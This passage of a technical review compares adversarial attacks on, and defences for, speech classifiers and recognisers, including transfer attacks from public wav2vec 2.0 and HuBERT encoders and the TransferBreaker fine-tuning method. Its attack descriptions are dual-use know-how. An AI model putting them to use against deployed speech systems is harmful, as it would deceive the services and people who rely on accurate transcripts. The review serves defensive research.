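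| Training method | XVector, clean | XVector, attacked | TC-ResNet, clean | TC-ResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no teacher | 96.43 | 3.09 | 94.95 | 2.67 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 94.70 | 80.33 | 93.69 | 79.25 |
| Ordinary distillation | 96.91 | 8.00 | 96.20 | 9.29 |
| ARD | 95.27 | 78.33 | 95.17 | 74.13 |
| RSLAD | 95.34 | 81.30 | 95.11 | 77.17 |
| VIC-KD | 95.92 | 86.08 | 95.39 | 83.30 |

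ARD and RSLAD are earlier robust distillation methods. ARD combines adversarial training with matching the teacher's outputs, and RSLAD also replaces the correct labels with the teacher's probabilities.

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training itself. TRADES alone raised XVector's accuracy under attack by 77 points and lowered its accuracy on clean speech by 1.7 points. VIC-KD added nearly 6 points under attack and recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. TC-ResNet's clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

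The abstract reports that VIC-KD improves on ARD by 12% and on RSLAD by 8%, which matches the relative differences for TC-ResNet in the table. Some of that improvement comes from the altered recordings, which VIC-KD used and the ARD and RSLAD models in the table apparently did not. When Guimarães and colleagues used the same alterations with ARD and RSLAD, both rose above the TRADES baseline, but VIC-KD still scored higher.

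A robust teacher does little to make a student robust unless the student also trains on perturbed audio. Ordinary distillation from an adversarially trained WavLM left the XVector student with 7.19% accuracy under attack. With VIC-KD, making the teacher robust first changed the student's robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training with VIC-KD took four times as long as with RSLAD, but the students run at the same speed.

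### Spoken Arabic letters

*Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* classifies isolated sounds a few hundred milliseconds long. The dataset has about 10,000 recordings in 112 classes, each an Arabic letter with one of three short vowels or none. A fixed wav2vec 2.0 model turns each recording into a series of vectors. The average of these vectors, which has 1,024 numbers, is the input to a small classifier.

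PGD training of this classifier lowered its clean test accuracy from 66% to 58.96%, although the abstract says it preserved clean accuracy. PGD attacks with an ε of 0.05 cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 65% to 32%. The paper reports a 9% drop for the adversarially trained classifier, which means its accuracy under attack was about 50% if the drop is nine points from 58.96%, or 56% if it is nine points from the ordinary classifier's 65%.

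The attack appears to change the averaged vectors, since every step after the first takes them as input. If so, an ε of 0.05 can't be expressed as an SNR, and nobody knows whether any recording would produce the perturbed vectors. Inaudible noise might also move a vector much further than 0.05, because wav2vec 2.0 had no adversarial training. The paper argues that its PGD examples imitate changes of speed and pitch, but nothing in the procedure it describes would make them do so.

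### Music emotion and interpretable models

In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) studied models that rate music on eight scales, such as sadness and tension. This is a regression task, so there is no decision boundary. The attack instead maximises the squared error, and they measure robustness by how much the mean absolute error grows.

The ordinary networks predict the ratings directly from a spectrogram. The interpretable one first predicts seven musical qualities, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then computes each emotion as a weighted sum of them. A listener can check which quality led to a prediction. As a control, the researchers trained a network with the same seven-number layer but did not train those numbers to match the musical qualities.

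The table gives clean performance over ten training runs. Correlation is between predicted and human ratings.

| Model | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Control | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Control, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Interpretable | 0.67 | 0.11 |

With an ε of 0.001, the error grew much less for the two adversarially trained networks than for the same networks without adversarial training. It grew about as little for the interpretable network, which had never trained on an adversarial example. Hoedt and colleagues show these results only as a box plot, without exact figures to compare with the clean error. The interpretable network also had a lower clean correlation, as low as those of the adversarially trained networks.

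The reported SNR of 32 to 37 dB suggests that the attack changed the waveform, because an ε of 0.001 gives that range for music with a plausible RMS of 0.04 to 0.07.

The interpretable network's robustness could come from additional training data rather than from its interpretability. To learn the seven qualities, it also trained on a second dataset of 5,000 clips, while the others had only the 360 film-music excerpts.

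The attack may also have been weaker than expected for 1,000 steps. The step size was 0.002, twice the budget, so clipping set every entry of the perturbation to exactly +0.001 or −0.001 at every step. The search jumped between corners of the permitted region and could not make the small corrections that normally make iterative attacks stronger than FGSM. Adversarial training used the same step size, with up to 50 steps on every fifth epoch.

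### Compared with transcription

VIC-KD is the closest comparison with speech recognition, because Joshi and colleagues tested a similar budget of 0.001. Under AutoAttack, the undefended XVector got only 3% of commands right, while Joshi and colleagues' recogniser still got about three quarters of the words right under PGD-7, a seven-step attack. Most of this gap probably comes from the difference between the attacks. AutoAttack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while PGD-7 was used to produce one specific false sentence. At a larger budget, 500 steps of the same attack made nearly the whole transcript wrong.

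After adversarial training, XVector misclassified about 20% of attacked commands with TRADES and 14% with VIC-KD. The fine-tuned recogniser had a lower word error rate (WER), 5.9%, but WER counts errors per word and XVector's score counts errors per command, so the comparison doesn't show that transcription is easier to defend. If word errors were independent, a recogniser with that WER would get only about 54% of ten-word sentences completely right.

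An attacker can use all 16,000 samples of a one-second clip to change a keyword spotter's single decision, but has only about 4,800 samples per word when a speech recogniser transcribes ten words spoken in three seconds. The recogniser can also use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one. However, it has far more possible wrong answers at each point than a spotter with 12 classes.

Results for speaker recognition, which also assigns one label per recording, were close to VIC-KD's. Pal and colleagues' PGD-trained model was 75.6% accurate under 40-step PGD at an ε of 0.002. Adversarial training therefore seems to protect classifiers well at around 30 dB. It is unknown whether classifiers would resist louder perturbations better than speech recognisers, because VIC-KD was tested at only one budget and Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned recogniser did not fail badly until ε reached 0.01.

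The differences in clean accuracy are harder to explain. More data per class may help. Clean accuracy fell by under two points with TRADES on Speech Commands, which has nearly 3,000 recordings of each word, and by seven points on the Arabic letters, which have about 90 recordings per class. But it fell far more on UrbanSound8K than on the Arabic letters, even though UrbanSound8K has almost 900 clips per class. This suggests the cause is how Sallo and colleagues trained their models or the size of their spectrogram perturbations.

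## What self-supervised pretraining gives without adversarial training

In self-supervised pretraining, a large network first learns from unlabelled speech, often tens of thousands of hours, without adversarial examples. It then learns a task such as transcription from a much smaller labelled set. Such models do well on ordinary speech, and many developers now build on them. If they also resisted deliberate perturbations, adversarial training might be unnecessary.

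### How the pretraining works

Most of these models share a design that *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) summarises. A convolutional network turns the raw waveform into a sequence of vectors, and a Transformer turns these into new vectors that depend on the surrounding speech. The base size has 12 Transformer layers and 90 million parameters, and the large size has 24 layers and 300 million. Pretraining hides some of the convolutional network's outputs and trains the Transformer to predict from the context what belongs in the gaps.

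In wav2vec 2.0, this is a multiple-choice task. The program rounds each hidden vector to an entry in a learned codebook, and the Transformer's output c has to resemble the correct entry q more than it resembles a set of wrong ones. The contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(cos(c, q)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(c, q′)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the correct entry and the wrong ones, and τ is a constant. If τ = 0.1 and the similarity is 0.8 to the correct entry and 0.5 to each of three wrong ones, the correct entry gets a probability of 0.87 and the loss is 0.14.

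HuBERT uses masked prediction instead. A clustering algorithm first sorts all frames into groups by their spectral features, and the network learns to predict the group of each masked frame. After some training, the algorithm clusters the frames again using HuBERT's own features, which make better labels. WavLM adds a denoising task. For transcription, developers usually add an output layer and fine-tune the network with the CTC loss.

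A model that has learned to fill gaps from context might be more robust when a perturbation damages a few frames, and its training data covers far more voices and rooms than a labelled corpus. But neither pretraining loss limits how far a worst-case perturbation can move the feature vectors, whereas adversarial training penalises this sensitivity. Developers also publish the pretrained weights, so an attacker can study features that many private systems share.

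### The same attacks on seven recognisers

Olivier and Raj ran the same attacks on four recognisers without pretraining and three based on wav2vec 2.0. Two of the four were encoder-decoder models, one built from Transformers and one from LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network). The other two were the encoders of those models, used alone with CTC. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack starts with a generous limit on the perturbation and tightens it after each success, so its SNR in the table reflects how loud the perturbation had to be. All WERs are percentages measured against the true transcript.

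| Recogniser | Clean WER | Targeted attack: success rate | Targeted attack: SNR | WER under genetic attack, 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02 | 66% | 14 dB | 25.49 |
| LSTM encoder | 6.15 | 91% | 23 dB | 24.27 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11 | 100% | 37 dB | 21.60 |
| Transformer encoder | 5.88 | 100% | 40 dB | 20.63 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 labelled hours | 6.27 | 100% | 35 dB | 13.19 |
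| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 labelled hours | 3.53 | 100% | 35 dB | 16.63 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 labelled hours | 2.85 | 100% | 32 dB | 11.08 |

The targeted attack made the pretrained recognisers output the attacker's chosen phrase every time, at noise levels that Olivier and Raj consider roughly imperceptible. The perturbations had to be 2 to 8 dB louder than for the Transformers without pretraining, but they were much quieter than those needed for the LSTMs.

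Pretraining did best against the genetic attack, which uses no gradients. The attack keeps a population of perturbations, scores each by the loss it causes, and breeds new ones from the best. It raised the WER of the wav2vec 2.0 models by 7 to 13 points and the other models' WER by 15 to 20. But this is a weak attack, designed for models that choose among ten keywords, and the test used only 100 utterances. An even simpler attack, which deletes the weakest frequency components without using the model, had little effect on any of the seven models above 20 dB.

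Encoder-decoder models were harder to attack with untargeted PGD than encoder-only models. Olivier and Raj suspect that the gradients of these deeper networks are less useful to an attacker, which would make the models look more robust than they are.

### A public encoder in a private recogniser

Olivier and Raj also attacked the wav2vec 2.0 base encoder before any fine-tuning for transcription. Their unsupervised attack used PGD to maximise the squared distance between the encoder's outputs for the clean and perturbed recordings. They then fed the perturbed recordings, unchanged, to all seven recognisers.

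At 30 dB, WER rose from 3.5% to 48.8% for the base model fine-tuned on 960 hours and from 6.3% to 28.6% for the model fine-tuned on 100 hours. Both shared the attacked encoder. WER rose by at most two points for the other five models, including the large wav2vec 2.0 model, which has its own pretrained weights. At 20 dB, the first two models reached 96.4% and 82.3%, while the large model's WER was 10.0%.

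Much of this transfer comes from shared weights, which models can have without pretraining. The LSTM encoder-decoder had a WER of 121% under a PGD perturbation computed at 25 dB on the LSTM encoder it contains. Pretraining makes shared weights common because many developers fine-tune the same few public models.

Targeted attacks did not transfer between recognisers without pretraining. The target WER, measured against the attacker's phrase, was 86% or more, even between the two LSTM models with a common encoder. In three of four wav2vec 2.0 pairs, it was between 48% and 63%, so the second model produced a good part of the phrase. One of those pairs was the large model and a base model, which share no weights.

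### Forcing a phrase on an unseen recogniser

Olivier and colleagues built a stronger version of this transfer attack. They minimised the summed losses of two public recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 large and HuBERT large, over 10,000 steps, and kept the perturbation that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec. They left dropout on during the attack, so the networks randomly ignored some of their units at every step. Without dropout, the attack on the public models was faster, but the perturbations no longer transferred.

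The 85 attacked recordings had an average SNR of 30 dB. The L-infinity limit of 0.015 would allow an SNR as low as about 10 dB for speech with an RMS of 0.05, so most changes must have stayed far below the limit. In the table, success for attacks meant to force a phrase is one minus the target WER. For attacks meant to ruin the transcript, it is the ground-truth WER, capped at 100%.

| Recognisers attacked by transfer | Forced phrase | Ruined transcript |
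|---|---|---|
| Six, pretrained on the same kind of audiobook speech as the public models | 50–81% | 100% |
| WavLM base, pretrained on a wider mixture | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, pretrained on Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The paper is mainly about forced phrases and gives the right-hand column too little attention. Recognisers without pretraining were safe from the attacker's phrase but still got at least 63% of the words wrong, so their advantage at 30 dB is small for a transcription service.

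These models differ in many ways besides pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues trained the wav2vec 2.0 architecture from scratch on 960 labelled hours. The resulting recognisers were less accurate than the pretrained ones, with WERs of 11.3% (base) and 9.1% (large). For a fairer comparison, they included a pretrained base model fine-tuned on only ten hours, whose WER was 11.1%.

Perturbations from the two large pretrained models had a 43% success rate against this ten-hour model, measured in characters. Against the base model trained from scratch, which had almost the same WER, the rates were 11% and 7%. Two random sentences agree in 15 to 20% of their characters by this measure, so only the 43% counts as a partial success. Perturbations from models trained from scratch failed against pretrained models (2 to 4%) and were barely above chance against other models trained from scratch (19 to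 23%). The ten-hour model and the base model trained from scratch have the same architecture and similar accuracy, so pretraining is the most plausible cause of the difference in success rates between them.

Pretraining alone is not enough for attacks to transfer, however, because the public recogniser that an attacker uses must also be accurate. The ten-hour model was easy to attack, but attacks made on it had success rates of only 13% and 6% against models with other pretrained weights.

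Olivier and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap in the features that models learn. Transcription can rely on many subsets of the cues in speech, so two models trained only to transcribe may rely on different ones. A model trained to predict hidden parts of the input must learn nearly all of them, so two such models share more features. An attack that makes a model output a complete sentence needs many features to respond as planned, so it should transfer between models only where the overlap is large.

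They tested the last step in two ways. On an image classifier, a perturbation that had to fix only the top class transferred more than 30% of the time, but the rate fell towards chance as the perturbation had to fix the order of more classes. On five small speech recognisers without pretraining, a perturbation that only had to put the word "but" in front of the correct transcript transferred 18% of the time on average. Precise targets are evidently harder to transfer. They did not measure the overlap itself, so that part remains a reasonable guess.

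### Attacks that ignore the task

Some developers freeze the pretrained encoder and train only a small model on top of it. An attacker may then know the encoder but not the task. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, tested such an attack on nine tasks, from keyword spotting to emotion recognition. They averaged the vectors from all the encoder's layers and used the basic iterative method to push this average as far as possible from its clean value. The attack did not use the small task model or its weighting of the layers.

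The table compares perturbations computed on the encoder in use, perturbations computed on the other encoder, and Gaussian noise of the same strength. Every score was perfect without an attack, which suggests that the test contained only recordings the systems handled correctly.

| Task and encoder | Same encoder | Other encoder | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword accuracy, wav2vec 2.0 | 65.7% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
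| Keyword accuracy, HuBERT | 64.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Intent accuracy, wav2vec 2.0 | 55.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| Intent accuracy, HuBERT | 69.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Transcription WER, wav2vec 2.0 | 19.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Transcription WER, HuBERT | 26.8% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Keeping the keyword classifier secret protects it only partly. An attack that did not use the classifier still caused it to misclassify about a third of the commands, and an attacker with full access can do much more damage. In experiments from 2026, undefended pretrained models had less than 10% robust accuracy at 30 dB.

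The perturbations were quiet. Five listeners were asked whether a reference matched the attacked or the original recording, and they chose correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The noise-to-signal ratio was about 0.7, apparently in percent. That corresponds to an SNR of 43 dB if the ratio compares amplitudes, or 22 dB if it compares energies.

For transcription with wav2vec 2.0, Wu and colleagues also measured how far the averaged vectors moved, relative to their length. At nearly the same strength, Gaussian noise moved them by 30%, perturbations made against HuBERT by 58%, and perturbations made against wav2vec 2.0 itself by 81%.

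### Resistance to noise and resistance to attacks

Pretrained models appear robust to random noise in experiments. Rajendran and Zou (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, added white noise to recordings and followed its effect through wav2vec 2.0. The difference between clean and noisy activations shrank from layer to layer, except at layer 11, as if the network were removing the noise. Some of the shrinkage may instead reflect differences in the general size of activations between layers. HuBERT was more robust than wav2vec 2.0 to white noise, changes of speed and missing pieces, but the comparison used the large version of HuBERT and the base version of wav2vec 2.0.

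*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest comparison for attacks. The benchmark has 114 kinds of disturbance. It includes two white-box attacks at SNRs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. Untargeted PGD computes a new perturbation for each recording, while the universal attack computes a single perturbation on a development set and adds it to every test recording. The table shows the English results. The column for noise and other ordinary disturbances divides the increase in WER by the loss of sound quality, so it only serves to rank the models. The attack columns give the increase in WER in percentage points, averaged over the four SNRs.

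| Model | Clean WER (%) | Ordinary disturbances | PGD | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia Canary | 6.0 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Nvidia Parakeet with CTC | 6.0 | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Whisper, which was trained on a huge collection of transcribed audio, handles ordinary disturbances best, and wav2vec 2.0 handles them worst. Under PGD the order is reversed, so choosing a model by its performance on noise would mean choosing the one least resistant to PGD. Under the universal perturbation the original order returns, and even the smallest Whisper model in the table beats both self-supervised models.

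Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec 2.0 models are the most robust to attacks, but their Spanish results support this less well than they suggest. A base model for Spanish did best, with error rising 33.8 points under PGD, but the large model's error rose 71.0 points, more than Whisper large's 65.0. It is also hard to attribute wav2vec 2.0's lead in English to pretraining, because the benchmark has no version of the model without pretraining. Shah and colleagues suggest the CTC loss as another possible cause, but Parakeet with CTC did badly, and Olivier and Raj found CTC encoders easier to attack with PGD than encoder-decoder models.

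PGD may be a poor attack on wav2vec 2.0, since Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded against it every time. Even if the PGD results are taken at face value, an increase of 31 points leaves wav2vec 2.0 large with an average WER of about 41%. This average includes perturbations at 10 dB, so it cannot be compared with results at a single SNR.

### Training with ordinary noise

Training with background noise instead of adversarial examples takes less computation, because adding noise requires no gradients. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four recognisers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: without augmentation, with small speed changes, and with speed changes, background noise and echo. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 300 recordings for each model.

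In the table, the number before each arrow is without augmentation, and the number after it is with all three kinds of augmentation. Segmental SNR averages the decibel values of short frames, so it isn't interchangeable with the SNRs above.

| Recogniser | WER on noisy speech (%) | Attack success (%) | Segmental SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.39 → 5.12 | 100 → 100 | 18.5 → 18.3 |
| Encoder-decoder, 5,000 word pieces | 19.52 → 11.51 | 88.3 → 74.0 | 9.3 → 6.7 |
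| Encoder-decoder, 1,000 word pieces | 21.08 → 14.35 | 98.3 → 96.0 | 19.4 → 15.9 |
| Transformer | 19.91 → 18.85 | 100 → 100 | 28.9 → 27.6 |

With noise augmentation, the attacker had to make the perturbation about 3 dB louder against the two encoder-decoder models, and failed somewhat more often. Results for the other two models hardly changed. Pizzi and colleagues recommend routine noise augmentation, which is sensible if only because it helps with noisy speech. But the attack still succeeds at least 74% of the time, so augmentation should not replace other defences.

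One result also raises doubts about the smaller differences. Training with speed changes alone lowered the segmental SNR for wav2vec 2.0 to 14.1 dB, a bigger effect than noise augmentation had on any model. Adding noise and echo to the speed changes brought it back up to 18.3 dB. If noise helps, adding it should not have reversed the effect, so results may vary a good deal between training runs.

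The wav2vec 2.0 row also shows that robustness to noise is a poor guide to robustness against attacks. Without augmentation, this recogniser made about a quarter as many errors on noisy speech as the others, but the attack still succeeded on every recording. A demonstration page for the paper under a later title, *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, adds examples of the genetic attack in which the noise-trained model makes the fewest errors. These examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the claim but add little evidence for it.

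### Training on several tasks

*Hear No Evil* tried to make the encoder harder to attack by giving it more to do. The encoder feeds a CTC output, an attention decoder and a classifier that tells American from Indian accents. With weights a and b between 0 and 1, the training loss is

a · [ b · L_CTC + (1 − b) · L_decoder ] + (1 − a) · L_accent

The table gives the target WER in percent under white-box PGD with an L2 budget of 2.0. Higher is better for the defender. For a five-second recording with an RMS of 0.05, that budget corresponds to an SNR of about 17 dB.

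| Outputs in training | Output that transcribes | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.53 | 7.14 |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.35 | 49.79 |
| CTC and decoder | Both | 61.55 | 20.40 |
| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 99.95 | 63.29 |
| Decoder and accent | Decoder | 97.60 | 57.75 |
| All three | Decoder | 100.65 | 67.04 |

A system that uses the CTC output to help produce the transcript is easier to attack than the decoder alone, because the attacker can steer the result through that output. Using the CTC output only in training makes the decoder more robust, and accounts for 13.5 of the 17.25 points by which the best model beats the plain decoder after 2,000 steps. The accent classifier, which the paper emphasises, adds the remaining 3.75.

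The extra outputs add little computation to training and none at inference. But the best model's target WER falls from 101% after 500 attack steps to 85% after 1,000, 74% after 1,500 and 67% after 2,000, with no sign of levelling off. Attackers who ran more steps would get more of their target phrase transcribed.

### Where pretraining could replace adversarial training

Pretraining does not replace adversarial training against targeted white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner's method made every wav2vec 2.0 recogniser tested output the attacker's phrase at a signal-to-noise ratio of 32 to 35 dB. The adversarially fine-tuned recogniser of Joshi and colleagues still had a word error rate of 91% against the target phrase after 500 PGD steps at about 14 dB. The attacks and models differ, but the noise in the second attack was also about ten times larger in amplitude.

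Under untargeted white-box attacks, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT may be somewhat more robust than other undefended recognisers, but their transcripts are still unusable on average. Keyword spotting allows a rough comparison between pretraining and adversarial training, since both were tested on Speech Commands with 12 classes. The frozen wav2vec 2.0 system kept 65.7% accuracy against an attack that did not use its classifier, while the adversarially trained XVector of Guimarães and colleagues kept 86% against an attack with full access to the model.

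Pretraining does the most harm in transfer attacks, because it gives the attacker a public model that resembles the private one. A developer who fine-tunes a public pretrained model therefore has more reason to use adversarial training. Pretraining clearly helped only against the genetic attack, and Olivier and Raj did not test whether adversarial training would have helped more.

None of these experiments includes an adversarially trained recogniser, so they cannot measure the difference. A fair test would take one architecture with and without pretraining, train each version with and without adversarial examples, and attack all four at the same SNR. Olivier and colleagues had the two versions without adversarial training in their wav2vec 2.0 models, and they name adversarial training among the defences that researchers should adapt to speech.

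## Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained speech models

A developer who adapts a public speech model to a new language or task can include adversarial examples in the training data. Joshi and colleagues took this approach in 2022 because adversarial training from scratch had trouble converging on speech. Studies from 2026 apply adversarial fine-tuning to much larger pretrained models, for which the developer must also decide which attackers to prepare for and which parts of the network to change.

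### Standard adversarial fine-tuning

The standard method solves the usual min-max problem with the pretrained weights as its starting point. Nafez and colleagues also keep the clean recordings in the loss, with a quarter of the weight of the attacked ones:

L(θ, x, y) + 4 · L(θ, x + δ, y)

They compute δ with ten steps of PGD with momentum. If g is the gradient at the current perturbation, each step is

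m ← 0.9 · m + g / ‖g‖₁

δ ← clip(δ + (ε/4) · sign(m), −ε, +ε)

The running total m retains most of the earlier gradients, so one unusual gradient rarely reverses the direction a sample is moving. This helps the perturbation work on other models too.

Their experiments cover four pretrained models: Whisper-medium, the faster Whisper-large-v3-turbo, a large wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 53 languages, and MMS-1B, a billion-parameter model covering more than 1,000 languages. They fine-tuned each one for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of speech per language from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read by volunteers. Training perturbations had an SNR of 22 dB and test perturbations 27 dB, so the training noise had 1.8 times the amplitude. The louder noise was meant to make up for a shorter search in training, where the attack took fewer than the 50 steps used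 in testing.

### Consistent attention in Whisper

The standard loss depends only on the transcript, so it does not directly indicate where in the network a perturbation does damage. Wang, Wu and Liu address this in *Adversarial Fine-tuning on Speech Foundation Model with Vulnerable Attention Consistency Regularization*, a paper for ICASSP 2026. They argue that developers who chose a foundation model for its accuracy will not accept the drop in accuracy that adversarial training caused in older recognisers.

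One method uses centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two sets of features are, to find the vulnerable layers of Whisper. It then adds two penalties to adversarial fine-tuning. The first limits how far the attention weights, which determine how much each position in the sequence draws on every other, diverge under attack, and the second keeps the features similar.

The experiments almost entirely use Whisper and LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks. Whisper handles this kind of speech well, so it is unclear whether the same layers are also weak for other languages or in noisy rooms.

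### Training against the public model

Standard adversarial fine-tuning prepares a model for an attacker who has its weights. A company that keeps its fine-tuned model private may expect a weaker attacker, who has only the public original. Fine-tuning without adversarial training gives little protection even against this attacker. In experiments by Nafez and colleagues, perturbations computed on the public models raised the average WER of the fine-tuned ones from 16.4% to 92.6%. When they fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on Polish parliamentary speech, increasing the data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

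Their method, TransferBreaker, combines three changes to the standard procedure. The most important is to compute perturbations on the frozen public model, f_b, and train the private model, f_t, to transcribe the results correctly:

δ_base = the δ within the budget that maximises L(f_b(x + δ), y)

min over f_t of the average of L(f_t(x + δ_base), y)

Training on δ_base is much easier than standard adversarial fine-tuning because, to first order, it only has to turn the private model's gradient away from the directions that harm the public model, while standard fine-tuning has to shrink the whole gradient. Suppose the entries of the private model's gradient all have the same size, and 70% of them have the same sign as the public model's. The public model's perturbation then pushes 70% of the samples in the harmful direction and 30% in the helpful one, so it raises the private model's loss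 by 40% of the maximum. If training reduces the agreement in sign to 50%, the perturbation becomes harmless, but the gradient is as large as before, and an attacker with the private weights could still exploit all of it.

The feature penalty acts on the output of the encoder, h:

(1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

Here d is the number of values compared. The penalty pulls the private model's features for attacked audio towards the public model's features for clean audio. It doesn't use the private model's own clean features, the more obvious target, because those drift during fine-tuning. Suppose a feature is 1.0 for clean audio in the public model, 1.2 for clean audio in the private model and 1.5 for attacked audio in the private model. The penalty in TransferBreaker is then 0.5² = 0.25, whereas a penalty based on the private model's clean features would be 0.3² = 0.09. A fixed target also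 rules out the trivial solution in which the network gives every recording the same features.

Tests support the choice. For Whisper-medium in Polish, the WER under attack was 28.4% with no penalty, 26.6% with the private model's own features as the target and 24.2% with the public model's. The order was the same for Portuguese and for wav2vec 2.0, though the differences for wav2vec 2.0 were smaller. How much the penalty steadies the features is a poor guide to how much it helps the transcript, however. In Polish, it reduced a measure of feature movement by 68% for wav2vec 2.0 and 42% for Whisper, but WER fell by only 1.7 points for wav2vec 2.0 and by 4.2 for Whisper. (These percentages come from the square roots of the published values. Every one of those values is the square of a whole number, so the researchers evidently squared a rounded average.)

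The last change prepares the model for attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker can run TransferBreaker on other recordings to produce a surrogate for the private model, and compute perturbations on that surrogate. Nafez and colleagues therefore train partly on perturbations computed from a mix of the public and private models' gradients. They first divide each gradient by its L1 norm so that neither model dominates. Over the ten steps of the search, the public model's weight falls linearly from 95% to 50% while the private model's rises from 5% to 50%, which favours perturbations that harm both models.

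For each update, the program chooses at random between δ_base and the mixed perturbation, with equal probability. The complete loss is

L(f_t(x), y) + 4 · L(f_t(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

### What each attacker achieves

The table gives average WERs in percent at 27 dB. A setting is one combination of model and language.

| What the attacker has | Settings | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
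|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public original | 12 | 92.6 | 42.8 | 27.8 |
| A surrogate of the private model | 6 | not reported | 45.0 | 43.1 |
| The private model itself | 4 | not reported | 57.6 | 57.8 |

TransferBreaker beat standard fine-tuning in all 12 settings, so its 15-point lead in the top row is reliable. Its WER under attack is about nine points above its clean WER, compared with 22 points for standard fine-tuning. It also worked with only about two and a half hours of training speech before augmentation, reducing Whisper-medium's WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0% in Finnish and from 94.3% to 34.6% in Vietnamese.

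The other defences that Nafez and colleagues tried did worse than TransferBreaker against this attacker. On Whisper-medium in Polish, TransferBreaker had a WER of 24.2%, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary speech denoiser in front of the fine-tuned model and 51.8% for a diffusion model meant to remove perturbations. Doubling the number of epochs of standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered the WER only from 44.0% to 41.5%.

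In principle, standard adversarial fine-tuning should cover this attack, because the public model's perturbations lie within the budget it searches. A model that had solved the min-max problem at 22 dB would not need special preparation for them. The bottom row shows that the standard models are far from a solution, with white-box WERs between 54.1% and 61.6%. TransferBreaker's were between 54.5% and 61.0%. Neither defended model would be usable, though both improve on ordinary fine-tuning, whose WER was already 84 to 110% in these settings under the weaker attack from the public model.

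Even these figures may be too favourable, because the attack ran for only 50 steps. Increasing the number of attack steps from 7 to 500 raised the WER of Joshi and colleagues' best system from 10% to 25%.

On the six settings common to both rows of the table, standard fine-tuning's WER rises from 37.6% to 45.0% when the attacker uses a trained surrogate instead of the public original, while TransferBreaker's rises from 24.0% to 43.1%. TransferBreaker's advantage therefore shrinks from 13.6 points to 1.9, and that remaining gap comes from single training runs without error bars. Comparing the full rows is misleading because they cover different settings, which makes standard fine-tuning seem to lose only two points. Nafez and colleagues also don't say whether the surrogate used against the standard models had standard fine-tuning. If it had TransferBreaker training instead, it was a poorer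 copy of those models, and their 45.0% WER may be too low.

Averages over the same six settings show what each change contributes (WER in percent):

| Perturbations and penalty in training | Attack from the public original | Attack from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Public model only | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| Public model only, with feature penalty | 21.2 | 56.0 |
| Public model and standard | 28.9 | 45.2 |
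| Public model and mixed gradients | 26.6 | 44.5 |
| TransferBreaker (all three changes) | 24.0 | 43.1 |

Training only on the public model's perturbations, with the feature penalty, gives the best protection against an attacker who has the original public model, but it is about 13 points worse than TransferBreaker against an attacker who uses a surrogate. TransferBreaker's mixed gradients account for most of that difference, though they lose some protection against the simpler attack, which uses the public model. Against a surrogate, they do only slightly better than standard adversarial examples (44.5% against 45.2%), so their main benefit over those examples is that they lose less protection against the simpler attack.

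### How much depends on secrecy

Nafez and colleagues also varied how much the attacker knows. Averaged over Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese, TransferBreaker produced a WER of 26% when the attacker had only the public original. The WER rose to 45% with a surrogate trained on Multilingual LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobooks, and to 49% with a surrogate trained on the private model's own data, differing only in the random seed. With the private weights, it was 58%.

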